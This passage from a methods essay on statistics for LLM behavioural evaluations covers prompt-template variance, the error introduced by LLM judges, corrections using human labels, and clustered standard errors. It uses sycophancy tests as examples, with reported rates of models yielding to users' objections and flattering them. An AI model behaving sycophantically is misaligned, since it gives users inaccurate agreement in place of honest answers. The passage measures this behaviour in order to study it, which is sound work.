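They then asked the same two models for free text, such as a blog post that takes a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions when it chose from a list but mostly disagreed with them when it wrote freely, and Mistral 7B did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition. The GPT-4 classifier that labeled the free text was at least 99% accurate against human annotations, so grading error does not explain these reversals. Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting any claim about a model's opinions to the setting that produced them.

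### Whether the model or the scoring is at fault

Many early results came from methods other than grading what a model wrote. Sclar and colleagues mainly used log-likelihood scoring, which takes the valid answer that the model assigns the highest probability as its choice. Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact text match on many tasks.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested whether such methods exaggerate the effect of wording. They ran 7 models on 6 benchmarks with 12 templates, and compared conventional scoring with an LLM judge that saw the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy had a standard deviation across templates of 28 points with log-likelihood scoring and 0.5 points with the judge. For the same four open models, the average correlation between different templates' model rankings rose from 0.30 to 0.92 with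 the judge. On the mathematics test MATH, a rule-based grader that recognized equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

The improvement was smaller on GPQA Diamond, where the correlation for the four open models rose from 0.15 to 0.50. That may only mean that their scores were too close to rank reliably.

This is strong evidence that rigid scoring inflated many reported effects, but it does not show that models ignore wording. Liu and Chu measured token probabilities directly, so a faulty answer-matching rule cannot explain their results. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's confidence in the correct answer into contributions from combinations of words. Even when a slight change to the template left the answer the same, 60% to 80% of the important contributions reversed direction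 or changed at least twofold. Such changes affect a behavioral rate only if they change the model's response. Qin and colleagues also compared 50 open models and found that larger and instruction-tuned ones were less sensitive, so the results from 2023 are a poor guide to the size of the effect in current models.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested some newer models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each type of change to the prompt, they recorded how much accuracy dropped from the original prompt to the worst variant.

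| Average drop in accuracy, in points | Typos and other word-level changes | Stray characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Choosing between two sensible templates is in effect choosing between paraphrases, and paraphrasing lowered the score of every model except GPT-5 by about a point or less. These small drops may understate the effect of paraphrasing, because a language model wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier to read. Romanou and colleagues also found that a single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, but this count includes swaps between models with nearly equal scores.

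Both explanations can be true, since wording does change what models do and bad scoring can make a small change look very large. An evaluator who sees a large difference between templates should read some of the responses before attributing the difference to the model.

### Template averages and single items

Rewording a prompt can change many individual answers but have little effect on average accuracy. In the study by Hua and colleagues, human graders checked Gemma 2's answers to 50 ARC-Challenge questions in all 12 templates. The model answered 14% of the questions correctly in some templates and incorrectly in others, but its average accuracy on the whole benchmark hardly varied across templates because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Across all six benchmarks, 27% of the questions that people checked had mixed results.

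A template can raise the score on some items and lower it on others, beyond any effect it has on the average. Statisticians call this an interaction between template and item. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) found that, across four models, this interaction accounted for an average of 54% of the variability on single items, and for more than 70% on some tasks. One template was rarely the best or the worst for every item.

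Romanou and colleagues report that changes to the prompt account for about half of the variance in most open models' scores and more than a quarter in the two commercial models' scores. These shares describe single items, so they don't imply that a benchmark's average would vary widely. They are also upper limits, because the researchers ran each prompt only once, so any randomness between runs counts as sensitivity to the prompt.

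In the fictional test, an interaction would add little error to a rate averaged over 100 scenarios. It would matter much more for a claim about one scenario, such as that model A gives way when a user disputes the date of a battle. Supporting that claim requires several templates for the same scenario, even if the 24% is stable.

### Questions without a correct answer

Changes in wording may affect a model's responses more when a prompt asks about opinions or propensities, because there is no correct answer to keep the responses steady. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, applied the same prompt changes to three tests with correct answers and three questionnaires about politics and values, using models from four families at temperature 0. They measured consistency, the share of a question's variants that produced the model's most common answer.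 It averaged 84.9% for questions with correct answers and 78.7% for opinion questions.

| Consistency by type of change | Questions with correct answers | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Near synonyms | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| Paraphrased instruction | 93.8% | 88.8% |
| Different option labels | 82.7% | 77.1% |
| Different layout | 87.3% | 74.3% |
| Different option order | 48.5% | 32.8% |

The figures for option order are hard to interpret because Kamal and colleagues don't make clear whether they matched reordered options to the originals before comparing answers, as they did with new labels. If they compared only letters, a model that always chose the same option would look very inconsistent. Without option order, the averages are 91% and 86%, and nearly half of the remaining gap comes from layout. Part of that gap may also come from the answer scales, since a change from "agree" to "strongly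 agree" counts as a different answer.

Opinion questions therefore seem more sensitive to presentation, though by less than the difference between the headline averages. These results are again for single items and do not measure how much a model's average position changes.

Refusals can depend heavily on how firmly the prompt demands an answer. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), models tended to refuse more when the prompt left the form of the answer open. Llama 3 8B refused 54.6% of such prompts on a task about offensive language. But the choice of prompt made almost no difference on a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

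### Writing templates for the same behavior

Several templates can estimate one rate only if they all test the same behavior. In the fictional test, "I don't think that's right" and "That doesn't look correct to me" apply about the same pressure. "I'm a professor of history and that's wrong" adds a claim of expertise, and a model that gives way may be responding to that claim.

*SyPS* (2026) deliberately varies such cues, presenting each situation in eight versions, from a neutral one to one that tells the model to judge independently of the user. The differences between versions are the result of interest, and an average over all eight would not describe the model's behavior in any one of them. Similarly, in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick refused in 29.8% of conversations when a user asked for its opinion directly, but in at most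 1% when the user argued a position. Evaluators should report such rates separately.

The choice of templates also affects how much wording appears to matter. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, using 10 prompts and collecting 100 responses to each. They then divided the variance among its sources.

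| Source of variance | Originality of the ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Repeated responses to one prompt | 10.6% | 33.7% |

Most of the rest came from interactions between model and prompt. The 36.4% share for prompts largely reflects deliberate strategies rather than extreme sensitivity to wording. Five of the ten prompts used such strategies, such as telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet. The four minor variations, which included a rewording and one with typing errors, scored about the same on originality as the baseline. A set of only minor variations would have given prompts a much smaller share.

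Even a minor instruction can have side effects. In one of the four variations, which banned titles and colons, the models produced fewer ideas and repeated themselves more often.

Someone should read every template before using it. Mizrahi and colleagues rejected 10% of the paraphrases that a language model wrote for one benchmark and about 16% for another. Romanou and colleagues accepted a change if it left the correct answer intact and removed no necessary information. That criterion isn't enough for a sycophancy test, because a rewording can meet it and still make the user sound pushier. A practical check is to have people rate how much pressure each template applies, without seeing the models' results.

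### Crossing templates with scenarios

The most informative design runs every scenario in every template. Let n be the number of scenarios, m the number of templates and K the number of responses to each prompt. As before, V is the between-item variance and W the within-item variance. Let P be the variance of the template averages and I the variance of the interaction. The error variance of the overall rate is then

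V/n + P/m + I/(n × m) + W/(n × m × K)

Only using more templates reduces P/m. Suppose that template averages in the fictional test have a standard deviation of 6 points and that there is no interaction. With one template, the error variance is 9.6 squared points from scenarios and responses plus 36 from the template, so the true standard error is 6.8 points. An evaluator who overlooks the template's variance would still calculate 3.1 points. The resulting nominal 95% interval would contain the average rate across templates of this kind in only about 63% of repetitions.

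Using four templates with 5 responses per template takes the same 2,000 calls to the model. It reduces the template's contribution to the variance from 36 to 9 and the standard error to 4.3 points. The table compares this design with others of the same size.

| Templates | Scenarios | Responses per prompt | Standard error for these templates only | Standard error for templates of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
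| 1 | 100 | 20 | 3.1 points | 6.8 points |
| 4 | 100 | 5 | 3.1 points | 4.3 points |
| 20 | 100 | 1 | 3.1 points | 3.4 points |
| 1 | 400 | 5 | 1.7 points | 6.2 points |
| 5 | 400 | 1 | 1.7 points | 3.2 points |

Writing three more templates helps a great deal and takes much less work than writing 300 more scenarios for a single template, which would barely help. The size of the benefit depends on the assumed standard deviation of 6 points across templates. Hua and colleagues found standard deviations of around 1 point or less for most models on ARC-Challenge under their judge, and Messing found that prompt wording had a negligible effect in a set of safety ratings. With a standard deviation of 1 point, using one template would raise the fictional test's standard error only from 3.1 to 3.3.

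An evaluator can estimate the standard deviation between templates from the test itself. Suppose four templates gave model A rates of 17%, 21%, 27% and 31%. The mean is 24%, and the standard deviation of the four rates is 6.2 points. Randomness in the responses accounts for a little of that. Each rate averages 500 responses to the same scenarios, so this noise has a variance of 0.0912/500, or 1.8 squared points. Subtracting this from the variance of the four rates leaves a standard deviation of 6.1 points. Four templates give only a rough estimate. If template averages follow a normal distribution, the true value could plausibly be from 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate. With ten templates, the range would be 0.7 to 1.8 times.

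As with scenarios, the choice of standard error depends on the target quantity. The smaller one is right if a company's product always sends the same instruction to the model, and the larger one is right if the templates represent other possible wordings. Psychologists use the term "fixed-effect fallacy" for treating a sample of test materials as the whole population, as Haase and colleagues point out. Even the larger standard error is likely to be too small, because templates written by one author or one language model probably resemble each other more than real users' objections do.

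The evaluator should report the rate for each template along with the mean. The mean of 24% describes a typical wording, but the highest rate, 31%, may be more relevant if users can rephrase an objection until the model gives in. The evaluator should also report the number of templates, because the spread between the highest and lowest rates grows as more are tried. If the rates have a standard deviation of 6 points, the expected spread is 12 points for four templates and 30 points for a hundred. The individual rates also help readers judge whether a difference between two prompts is larger than rewording alone would produce. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) provides a formal test for this comparison.

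## Checking the grader and counting its error

The fictional test used a single grader. If that grader was an LLM judge, some of its errors are noise, because it may score the same response differently a second time and another judge might be stricter. Other errors are bias, which pushes the rate consistently up or down.

Two numbers describe the bias of a yes-or-no judge. Sensitivity is the share of responses showing the behavior that the judge catches. Specificity is the share of the other responses that it correctly clears. Together they determine what the judge will report on average:

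observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

If model A truly gives way 20% of the time, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity reports 22%. At a true rate of 1%, it reports 5.9%, because most of its positives are false alarms, and at 80% it reports only 73%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prove in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that imperfect judges overstate low rates and understate high ones.

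The number of scenarios does not appear in this formula. A larger test averages out the judge's random errors, but the estimate still converges to 22%, not 20%. A larger test also does not average out the noise from the choice of judge, because the same judge grades every scenario.

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, warn that even a judge with 95% accuracy can distort a result if its errors are related to what the researcher is studying. Suppose models A and B gave way equally often, and the judge wrongly marked 5% of A's responses as giving way but made no mistakes on B's. The judge would be 97.5% accurate overall but would create a false five-point difference between the models.

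### Measuring how much depends on the judge

Messing's framework, total evaluation error, starts from a mixed model, which treats each score as an overall average plus adjustments for the item, the wording of the prompt, the temperature and the judge. Further adjustments cover pairs of these, such as a judge being unusually harsh on one item, and the remainder is random variation. The evaluator runs a small pilot in which every judge grades every item under every wording, and software estimates how much each kind of adjustment varies.

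The evaluator can then project the error of a planned evaluation with a formula like the one for crossing templates with scenarios. With n items, j judges and w wordings, the main terms are

item variance/n + judge variance/j + item-by-judge variance/(n × j) + wording-by-judge variance/(w × j)

Messing applied this to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Four models each answered 36 prompts. Three refusals were dropped, and three LLM judges rated each of the remaining 141 responses as safe or unsafe. The responses stayed the same throughout, so "wording" here means the wording of the judge's instructions.

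| Source of variance in the average safety score | Share | Shrinks with more items? |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' overall strictness | 43.8% | No |
| Differences among items within a hazard category | 20.8% | Yes |
| Item-by-judge | 16.7% | Yes |
| Wording-by-judge | 12.4% | No |
| Wording alone | under 0.5% | No |

The two large terms that do not shrink as items are added make up 56% of the variance, so even an unlimited number of items would have lowered the standard error by no more than a quarter. Going from one judge and one wording to three of each lowered the projected standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Three judges are too few to estimate the variance among judges precisely, but the result didn't depend on any one of them. The three judge-related terms made up 73% of the variance with the full panel and 68% to 83% when Messing dropped any one judge.

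The opposite is true for MMLU, where adding items first is better because the benchmark has an answer key and needs no judge. Prompt wording accounts for only 2.7% of the variance on MMLU, but that figure depends on sensible scoring. Messing left out a fifth wording. It did not tell the models to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Counting those as wrong would have raised the share for wording to 70%.

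### Why a larger test can have a worse interval

An interval based on a single judge, like one based on a single template, narrows around the wrong value as the test grows. Suppose equally suitable judges differ in strictness, so that the rates they would report for model A have a standard deviation of 3 points. An evaluator picks one judge and computes the usual interval. The table shows how often that interval would contain the average rate across all such judges.

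| Scenarios | Computed standard error | Intervals that contain the target |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.1 points | 84% |
| 400 | 1.5 points | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 16% |

Messing found the same effect in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better response. He replaced the voters with one LLM judge given one set of instructions, and took the average over three judges and five sets of instructions as the target. The conventional 95% interval performed reasonably well with 100 matches but contained the target only 78% of the time with 2,000. Intervals that included the variance from judges and instructions still contained the target at least 95% of the time.

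### Three votes from one judge

Many evaluators try to make grading more reliable by running one judge three times and taking the majority verdict. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) used this method to audit sycophancy in eight versions of Google's Gemini models, with Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview as the judge. The judge's three votes agreed on about 98% of responses.

Keough then had three more judges, from three laboratories, each score a sample of 1,200 of the responses three times on a five-point scale of sycophancy. Differences among the responses accounted for 67.2% of the variance in the votes. The remaining third was noise, of which 54% came from differences between judges and 46% from the same judge changing its score between votes. Keough had to reconstruct the original judge's votes from their recorded means and standard deviations. When that judge was excluded, differences between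 judges accounted for 45% of the noise.

Repeated votes from one judge reduce only the noise that comes from the judge's own inconsistency. If Keough's 54% figure holds and an evaluator averages the votes, the noise left in a response's score would be as follows.

| Votes on each response | Noise variance remaining |
|---|---|
| One vote | 100% |
| Three votes from one judge | 69% |
| Unlimited votes from one judge | 54% |
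| One vote from each of three judges | 33% |

Taking one vote from each of three different judges is therefore much better than taking three votes from the same judge. The benefit is greatest for borderline responses. The highest and lowest of the four judges' average scores were typically 0.14 points apart on responses that the original judge had scored as clean, compared with 1.66 points on moderately sycophantic ones.

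### Checking the judge against people

Messing's framework and Keough's panel both measure how much judges disagree, but judges that share a mistake will agree, so finding shared mistakes requires human labels.

Keough compared the original judge's verdicts with those of a human panel on 73 responses. The judge agreed with the panel on 95.9% of them, but a judge that labeled every response non-sycophantic would have agreed on 87.7%, because the panel found only nine sycophantic. The original judge flagged six of those nine (a sensitivity of 66.7%) and none of the other 64 (a specificity of 100%).

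The human labels also have weaknesses, which Keough discloses. He was one of the five raters, and three were family members. Pairs of raters agreed moderately on the yes-or-no verdict, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.58 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed poorly on the five-point scale, where the average was 0.21. Keough also chose responses on which the judge's votes had differed widely. The judge probably does better on clear cases, so 66.7% may be too low for the audit as a whole. However, the sample also leaves out any mistakes the judge makes consistently.

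A judge's verdicts can match people's and still be the wrong ones to report. Keough's judge passed any response that declined the user's request, even if the tone was flattering. It passed 93.7% of the responses it had scored as moderately sycophantic.

### Correcting the rate

If the judge's error rates are known, the formula for the observed rate can be turned around:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

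Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If the fictional test's judge had the error rates that Keough measured, model B's observed rate of 20% would become 0.20/0.667, or 30%, and model A's 24% would become 36%.

That 30% rests on nine positive cases. An exact 95% interval for six successes out of nine runs from 30% to 93%, and dividing 20% by each of those sensitivities gives corrected rates of 67% and 22%. An interval for the corrected rate has to combine this uncertainty with the sampling error of the test. Lee and colleagues add three variances and then divide by the square of (sensitivity + specificity − 1):

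- the variance of the observed rate
- the variance of the estimated specificity, multiplied by (1 − corrected rate)²
- the variance of the estimated sensitivity, multiplied by (corrected rate)²

They also add one success and one failure to the counts behind each error rate, because intervals based on small counts are otherwise too narrow. They shift the center of the interval slightly as well. For model B, with the population standard error of 2.9 points for the observed rate, their method gives these results.

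| Treatment of the judge's error rates | 95% interval for model B |
|---|---|
| Ignored | 14% to 26% |
| Corrected, with error rates assumed to be exact | 21% to 39% |
| Corrected, with sensitivity estimated from 9 positive cases | 18% to 51% |
| The same, with unlimited scenarios | 20% to 48% |
| Corrected, with sensitivity estimated from 90 positive cases | 19% to 39% |

About two thirds of the variance behind the third interval comes from estimating the sensitivity. Adding even an unlimited number of scenarios would barely narrow the interval, but finding 81 more positive cases for people to label would cut its width from 33 points to about 20.

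Lee and colleagues tested their interval in simulations with 1,000 test responses, 200 human labels, and a judge that had 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Their interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. The interval computed from raw judge scores almost never did, except at the few true rates where the judge's false positives and false negatives nearly canceled out.

An evaluator who has human labels could also estimate the rate from those labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when their correction is more precise than this, assuming unlimited judge scores. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 89% on both when the true rate is 20%, and about 96% when it is 5%. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another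 benchmark of response quality.

### Separate labels for each model

The correction fails badly when a judge is only slightly better than chance, because the divisor is close to zero and magnifies every error. It can also fail when an evaluator measures the judge's error rates on one model and applies them to another. Suppose the judge catches 90% of the cases where model A gives way, because A does so plainly, but only 66.7% of B's, because B hedges. With perfect specificity, the observed rates of 24% for A and 20% for B would correspond to true rates of 27% and 30%, reversing the models' ranking.

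Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this in MMLU-Pro biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was barely better than chance at grading Gemma's answers and considerably better with Qwen's.

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma 3 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
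| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using the same error rates to correct every model's score gave a worse result than no correction. Prediction-powered inference, a different way of using human labels, was the only method that identified the leading model correctly, though its interval did not contain the true lead. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity for each model and weakening the conclusion if the judge is poor or the models' error rates differ. On mathematics questions, the shared correction gave a confident wrong answer even though the differences in error rates were small enough to be due to chance.

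### Combining a few human labels with many judge labels

Prediction-powered inference starts from the average human score on a random sample of responses. It then uses the judge to adjust for how that sample happens to differ from the whole test:

estimate = human average on the sample + weight × (judge average on all responses − judge average on the sample)

Suppose people find that a model gives way on 26% of a random sample, while the rate from the judge's labels is 21% on the same sample and 20% on all the responses. With a weight of 1, the 1-point difference between the judge's two rates lowers the estimate from 26% to 25%. A version called PPI++ chooses the weight that minimizes the variance. When the judge is uninformative, the weight falls toward 0 and the estimate stays close to the human average, which is why PPI++ works better with poor judges.

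Lee and colleagues defend the sensitivity-and-specificity correction, arguing that it remains valid when the behavior is more common in the test than in the labeled data, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Prediction-powered inference becomes biased in that situation. This bias matters when an evaluator reuses old labels, but it doesn't arise if people label a random sample of the test itself, which is also safer given Fiedler's results.

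Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, built this method into evalstats, an open-source Python package that produces corrected intervals and significance tests. He gives a formula for how many human labels the combined data are worth:

effective number of labels = human labels / (1 − ρ² × (1 − human labels / all items))

ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and people's. With 30 human labels, 300 judge scores and a ρ² of 0.4, the data are as informative as about 47 human labels. Arawjo considers a judge worth using once ρ² reaches 0.4 and says it adds almost nothing below 0.2. A judge can miss many cases and still be useful. With Keough's error rates and a true rate of 30%, ρ² would be 0.58, enough to double the effective number of human labels if people labeled a tenth of the responses.

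Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per model or condition, and evalstats does not report corrected results with fewer than 15. The evaluator must choose the labeled items at random and must not use them to improve the judge's instructions, because the judge would then look more accurate on those items than on the rest.

To check the corrected tests, Arawjo simulated about 3.7 million comparisons with no real difference, varying the judge's bias and noise, the sample size and the type of score. The corrected tests produced false positives at close to the intended 5%. Tests on raw judge scores often produced far more, even when the judge agreed well with people. On five-point ratings, these false positives were most common when standard measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers often call "almost perfect". With yes-or-no scores, the false-positive rate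 could be about 37% even at a kappa of 0.81. A likely explanation is that less random noise improves a judge's agreement with people but also makes any consistent bias toward one condition easier to mistake for a real difference.

Using a panel of judges does not solve this problem. Arawjo took 860 student essays on four topics, which trained raters had already scored, and averaged the scores of six LLM judges. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the panel's agreement with the raters was 0.66, which is conventionally called "substantial". The panel's scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the raters' scores for all 860 essays did not (p = 0.47). The panel had overrated essays on one topic and slightly underrated those on another. After correction with the sample's 120 human labels, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Across 300 random choices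 of which essays to label, the corrected test found a significant difference 5% of the time.

Adding judges, as Messing advises, reduces the error from any one judge's peculiarities, but only human labels, which Arawjo insists on, can reveal a bias that the judges share.

In the fictional test, the evaluator would sample whole scenarios, because responses to the same scenario are not independent. People could grade all of model A's responses in 30 randomly chosen scenarios, which would take 600 labels, and then do the same for model B. The evaluator would have to average the scores within each scenario before applying evalstats's correction, because evalstats cannot yet combine the correction with repeated runs. If ρ² between the judge's and people's scenario averages were 0.8, the corrected estimate would be about as precise as one from 68 human-graded scenarios. The standard error for model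 A would be about 3.7 points, compared with 5.6 from the 30 human-graded scenarios alone. The standard error from the raw judge scores is smaller, at 3.1 points, only because it leaves out the judge's error.

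## Analyzing responses that are not independent

Most formulas for standard errors assume that observations are independent, so that each new one adds as much information as the last. Responses in a behavioral evaluation rarely meet this assumption. If model A has given way in all of its first 19 responses to a scenario, it will very likely give way in the 20th too, so that response adds little information. Counting it as a full observation makes the confidence interval too narrow. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, calls this error pseudoreplication, a term from the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert.

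### How responses come to be related

Repeated runs of one prompt are the most obvious source of dependence, but different items can also be related. Reading tests ask several questions about one passage, so a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Multilingual tests include related items because they translate each question into several languages. Safety tests often build hundreds of prompts from a few templates and families of paraphrases, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that the number of prompts then overstates how much information the test contains. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, is an extreme case. It has about 45 questions per maintenance rule, and the intraclass correlation among questions from the same rule averaged 0.90 across 30 models.

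Some prompts are related in ways that the data don't record. For his audit of sycophancy in Gemini models, Keough wrote ten sample prompts for each of seven categories and had Claude Opus 4.5 write the rest of the 350. Prompts that one model wrote from the same ten examples probably resemble each other, but the data don't show how much.

The software that runs a test can also make responses depend on each other. If it sends all the prompts in one conversation, the model's earlier answers stay in its context and may make later answers more consistent with them. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns that some research software stores a response and returns it whenever the same prompt is repeated. Twenty copies of a stored response would look like perfect consistency. Evaluators can avoid both problems by starting a new conversation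 for each response and turning off this storage.

### The design effect

The statistician Leslie Kish introduced the design effect, the ratio of the correct variance to the pooled variance, in 1965 for surveys that interview people in groups, such as households. For clusters of equal size, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

where m is the number of responses per cluster. To see why, suppose that a single response has a variance of 1 and the intraclass correlation is ρ. Averaging m responses from one cluster shrinks only the variance within the cluster, so the average has a variance of ρ + (1 − ρ)/m. The average of m independent responses would have a variance of 1/m. Dividing the first variance by the second gives the formula.

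The fictional test has 20 responses per scenario and an intraclass correlation of 0.5, so its design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5, or 10.5. Dividing the 2,000 responses by 10.5 gives an effective sample size of about 190. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect, about 3.2, which raises it from the pooled 1.0 point to the correct 3.1 points for scenarios of this kind.

Repeating each prompt more times can never raise the effective sample size above the number of clusters divided by the intraclass correlation, which here is 200. Large clusters can also make the effective sample size much smaller than the number of responses, even when the correlation is small. With 100 responses per cluster and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the design effect is almost 6.

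The table compares the fictional test with three real ones. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected five responses from each of four models to 120 prompts.

| Test | Responses per cluster | Intraclass correlation | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional test, model A | 20 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 190 of 2,000 |
| *Who Gets Named* | 20 | 0.258 | 5.90 | 407 of 2,400 |
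| Keough's audit | 25 | 0.171 | 5.15 | 1,716 of 8,830 |
| *DiagnosticIQ* | 45 | 0.90 | about 40 | about 130 of roughly 5,200 |

Clusters often differ in size, and using the average size for m is then a reasonable approximation (*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, 2026). The effective sample size gives the right variance, but putting it into an exact formula for counts, as if the test had 190 independent responses, is only a rough heuristic (*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*).

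### Clustered standard errors

A clustered standard error adjusts for related responses directly, without an estimate of the intraclass correlation or an assumption that clusters are equal in size. Miller gives the formula

clustered variance = usual variance + (sum of products within clusters) / n²

where n is the total number of scores and the clustered standard error is the square root of the result. Each product multiplies the deviations of two scores in the same cluster from the overall average. If scores in a cluster tend to be high together or low together, most products are positive and the variance grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

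Suppose model A gives way in all 20 responses to one scenario. Each response scores 1, which is 0.76 above the average of 0.24. The usual formula counts 0.76² once for each response, or 20 times. The clustered formula also counts it once for each of the 380 ordered pairs of different responses, so the scenario contributes 20 times as much to the variance.

Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H contain questions about passages of text, and MGSM contains school mathematics questions in ten languages.

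| Test | Questions | Clusters | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

Squaring the ratios gives design effects of about 9.3 for DROP, 1.2 for RACE-H and 3.5 for MGSM. DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its effective sample size is only about 1,030, compared with 2,890 for RACE-H. This is partly because DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H has about three, and partly because scores within a passage are more alike on DROP. Solving the design effect formula for the intraclass correlation gives roughly 0.54 for DROP, 0.09 for RACE-H and 0.28 for MGSM.

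Miller concludes that the confidence intervals for reading tests in Meta's Llama 3 technical report are probably too narrow. His ratios range from 1.10 to 3.05, which is a good reason to calculate the adjustment for each test. They come from tests with correct answers and can't be applied to tests of sycophancy or refusal.

### Keough's audit

Keough sent each of his 350 prompts to eight Gemini models under three conditions: no special instructions, a short instruction not to agree with false premises, and a long reasoning procedure. In his original tests, he treated the resulting 8,830 responses as independent. He discloses this as a limitation and estimates that a clustered analysis would make his intervals about 2.3 times as wide (the square root of his design effect, 5.15).

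The factor of 2.3 applies to the average of all 8,830 responses, but most of the averages that matter in the audit cover only part of the data, and each needs its own design effect. Each generation of Gemini models gave about seven to nine responses per prompt, so with the same intraclass correlation, the interval for one generation would need to be only 1.4 to 1.6 times as wide. The correlation might also change, because Keough's 0.171 counts differences between models and between instructions as variation within a prompt. Among responses from one model under one instruction, the prompt would probably account for a larger share of the variance.

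Keough found that sycophancy rose in Gemini 2.5 and fell again in Gemini 3.0. On his five-point scale, the average scores without special instructions were 1.90 for Gemini 2.0, 2.64 for 2.5 and 2.01 for 3.0. He first used a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the responses together, and got a statistic of 293.57. He then used a Friedman test, which ranks the three generations separately within each prompt and so treats the 350 prompts as the independent units. The finding held, with a statistic of 243.49 and a p-value of about 10⁻⁵³.

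The clustered test lowered the statistic by only a sixth. Dividing the original statistic by the design effect of 5.15, a common way to adjust tests of this kind, would have lowered it to 57. The actual reduction was much smaller because every generation answered the same prompts. A prompt that invites flattery raises the scores of all three generations, so it affects the overall average far more than the differences between generations.

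Keough says that the direction of every main effect survives a clustered analysis, but he reports a clustered test only for the comparison of generations. He also found that the correlation between sycophancy and untruthfulness rose from 0.30 in Gemini 2.0 to 0.50 in Gemini 3.0. He warns that his test of this increase overstates the evidence, because its formula assumes that the two generations answered different prompts.

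### Comparisons within and between prompts

*Who Gets Named* argues that applying a prompt-level design effect to comparisons between models "would correct in the wrong direction", because every model answered every prompt. This is sometimes true. Suppose two models have equal variances and the same intraclass correlation, and each gives K responses to every prompt. The variance formulas from the first section then give

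design effect for the difference = 1 + (K × (1 − r) − 1) × intraclass correlation

where r is the correlation between the two models' true rates across prompts. With 20 responses per scenario and an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the results are as follows.

| Correlation between the models' rates | Design effect for the difference |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 |

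The full design effect applies if the models give way in unrelated scenarios, but if they give way in exactly the same ones, even the pooled interval is too wide. In this example, the pooled interval goes from too narrow to too wide when the correlation between the models passes 0.95. With five responses per model and prompt, as in *Who Gets Named*, this happens at 0.8. The correlation between two models could easily be lower than that, so an analyst should work from the paired differences between models instead of assuming that shared prompts have solved the problem.

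When an evaluator compares groups of prompts, such as disputes about history and disputes about science, each scenario belongs to only one group, so differences between scenarios do not cancel and the full design effect applies. *Who Gets Named* recommends calculating the design effect separately within each group, because pooling the groups counts the difference between them as variation among prompts and makes a real effect harder to detect. In one of its comparisons between query languages, the design effect was 3.83 within groups and 5.35 on the pooled data.

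### Averaging, clustering and resampling

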